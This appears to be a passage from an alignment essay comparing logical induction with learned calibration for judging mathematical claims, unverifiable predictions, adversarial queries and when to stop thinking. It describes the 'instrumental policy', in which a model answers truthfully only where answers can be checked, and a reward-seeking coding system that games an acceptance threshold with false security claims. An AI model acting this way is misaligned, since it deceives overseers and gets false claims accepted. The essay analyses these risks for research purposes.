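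Logical induction doesn't provide a figure for this case. A logical inductor's response to the new bound would depend on which traders had made money from earlier partial results, and the criterion allows any response on any one day. But it rules out predictable errors that persist. If the price of each conjecture kept drifting upwards in the week after a new partial result, a trader could buy at once and sell a week later, so over a long enough series of conjectures the drift would have to stop. One could test a language model for similar drift by checking whether its confidence tends to keep moving in the same direction after a new partial result.

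Adding more mathematics doesn't automatically help either. *Embedded Agency* warns that a reasoner that combines logic with probability can behave pathologically as it takes in more and more true mathematical statements. ARC wants heuristic estimators that would weigh the argument behind the new bound directly, but nobody has built a general one.

### Claims that nobody will ever check

Suppose engineers want to know whether a control program will ever issue a dangerous command, but running it to the end would take 10³⁰ steps. They can run millions of shorter programs and train a model by rewarding it for good forecasts of the results. They then have to trust the model on a program unlike any they ran.

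Developers can train a model only on sentences simple enough for them to find out which are true. Christiano called this the key difficulty with treating logical reasoning as ordinary learning. He thought a model might extend something as simple as multiplication to harder cases. But judging arbitrary claims draws on many abilities at once, and he would have been "completely unsurprised" by pathological behaviour on the hard claims. Training on people's best guesses about those claims wouldn't solve the problem, because the model would learn to predict the guesses.

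Learned confidence can go wrong in a way that is especially hard to detect. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* discusses what Christiano calls the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answer will score best. A model following this policy gives the true answer where people can check, and otherwise gives one that seems plausible and is consistent with its other answers. On every question with an answer key, it behaves identically to a model that estimates the truth.

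A defender of learned confidence can point out that mathematicians also train on solved exercises and then make sensible guesses about unsolved problems. *What does it mean for correct operation to rely on transfer learning?* shares Christiano's pessimism but grants that the situation isn't hopeless, since the claims one can test resemble those one can't. Developers can also measure how well the skill transfers by training a model on programs of up to 1,000 steps and testing it on programs of a million and then a billion steps. If the model stayed calibrated, that would be real evidence, but the target would still be 21 powers of ten away, and a model following the instrumental policy would pass all of these tests.

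Christiano's tentative remedy was a game between two models. The first assigns probabilities to sentences, and the second is rewarded for finding inconsistencies among them. Suppose the first model is confident that a property holds for 0 and that it holds for each number's successor whenever it holds for the number itself, but doubts that it holds for 1,000,000. The second model can repeatedly halve the range and find, in about 20 steps, two neighbouring numbers about which the first model's beliefs differ. The game can therefore push the first model towards consistency even on claims that nobody will ever check. But the second model can always find some inconsistency, so it has to look for those that matter to the question. Christiano had no principled way to make it do so, and wrote that the scheme was useless without one.

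Logical induction offers a guarantee of sorts for the control program, because a logical inductor learns to predict the results of slow programs long before they finish. But it learns from earlier results, and engineers who have to decide this year can't tell whether it has had enough of them. If the axioms never decide a sentence, two logical inductors can converge on very different probabilities for it, and more computation won't make them agree.

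### Confidence under attack

A model can be well calibrated on the claims people happen to ask about and still fail badly on claims chosen to fool it. Suppose a company accepts a claim such as "this code never reveals the password" whenever a model assigns it a probability of at least 99 per cent, and the model rates only 1 false claim in 10,000 that highly. A coding system that earns a reward for each acceptance drafts 50,000 false claims and submits the one the model rates highest. If the model's mistakes are independent, there is a 99.3 per cent chance that the company accepts the claim.

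For code, the best reply is to require a proof and ignore the model's confidence. Where a proof would take too much work, developers can train the model against an attacker, or accept a claim only when several separately trained models agree. These methods help, but Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) still listed robustness against adversaries among the problems not fully solved in early 2026, even though models had become better aligned on several measures as they became more capable.

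Logical induction may not protect the company, although it seems suited to this problem because its definition limits what an adversary can win. The definition still allows each trader to win a large amount before its winnings stop growing, and the company may not survive accepting even one false claim about its passwords.

In the discussion of Dewey's essay, Christiano wrote that logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning, and that the most promising remedies apply to both. He took this as a reason to work on the shared problems before more specialized ones such as logical uncertainty. Another participant, thinking of Solomonoff's predictor, replied that an ideal with such problems is probably the wrong ideal, and that theorists should look for a better one.

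Unfamiliar claims pose a milder form of the same problem. Dewey hoped that a learned system would recognise when a claim was beyond its competence. A single probability doesn't convey this, because 50 per cent can mean that a claim is like a fair coin toss or that the reasoner hasn't started thinking about it. Distinguishing the two requires knowing how much the probability is likely to change.

### Beliefs about later beliefs

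Suppose a model assigns a lemma a 60 per cent probability of being true, but predicts that after an hour's work its estimate will be 80 per cent on average. If it treats that later estimate as reliable, it should assign 80 per cent now.

Training has the best chance in this case out of the five, because the missing answer does arrive. Developers can let the model work for the hour, record its new probability, and reward it for having predicted that figure. But a model can predict its later probability accurately even when that probability is wrong. Some models were worse calibrated on logic problems after solving them than before. If a model always ends up at 95 per cent and is right half the time, this training will teach it to say 95 per cent from the start.

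Logical induction supplies an answer that earlier theories lacked, a theorem that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs. The trust is justified because traders would exploit those beliefs if they stayed predictably wrong. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model, but it suggests measuring whether a model's present confidence equals the average of its later confidence, and whether the later confidence is more accurate. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Developers can run both tests today without running a logical inductor, which is close to the kind of usefulness that Soares predicted.

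### When to stop thinking

Suppose a contract pays its buyer $100 if a certain claim is true and costs the buyer $100 if it is false, and a model gives the claim a 60 per cent chance of being true. Accepting the contract is worth $20 on average. Another hour of computation costs $5 and has a 10 per cent chance of settling the claim. If it does, the buyer accepts the contract only if the claim is true. If it doesn't, the buyer accepts the contract anyway. Before subtracting the cost of the computation, the average value rises by $4 to $24, so the hour isn't worth $5. If the chance of settling the claim were 20 per cent, the value would rise by $8 to $28, and the hour would be worth paying for.

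So the decision depends on a second probability, about what the thinking will achieve, and estimating that takes computation too. A commenter on Dewey's essay gave the example of a machine that should spend less effort choosing oil for its bearings than deciding what counts as a human being. Working out how to divide the effort also takes effort.

Developers can train a model to stop thinking at a sensible point by rewarding correct answers and penalizing computation. That should work for problems like those in training. But the forecasts in geometric analysis were far too optimistic, which suggests that on open conjectures a model would overestimate what another hour of thinking could achieve, and so think for too long.

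Logical induction offers less here than training does, because the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues can't focus its computation on a chosen question. The most relevant research is on metareasoning and belongs to neither side of the dispute. Another commenter recommended Nick Hay's work on metareasoning with the computer scientist Stuart Russell.
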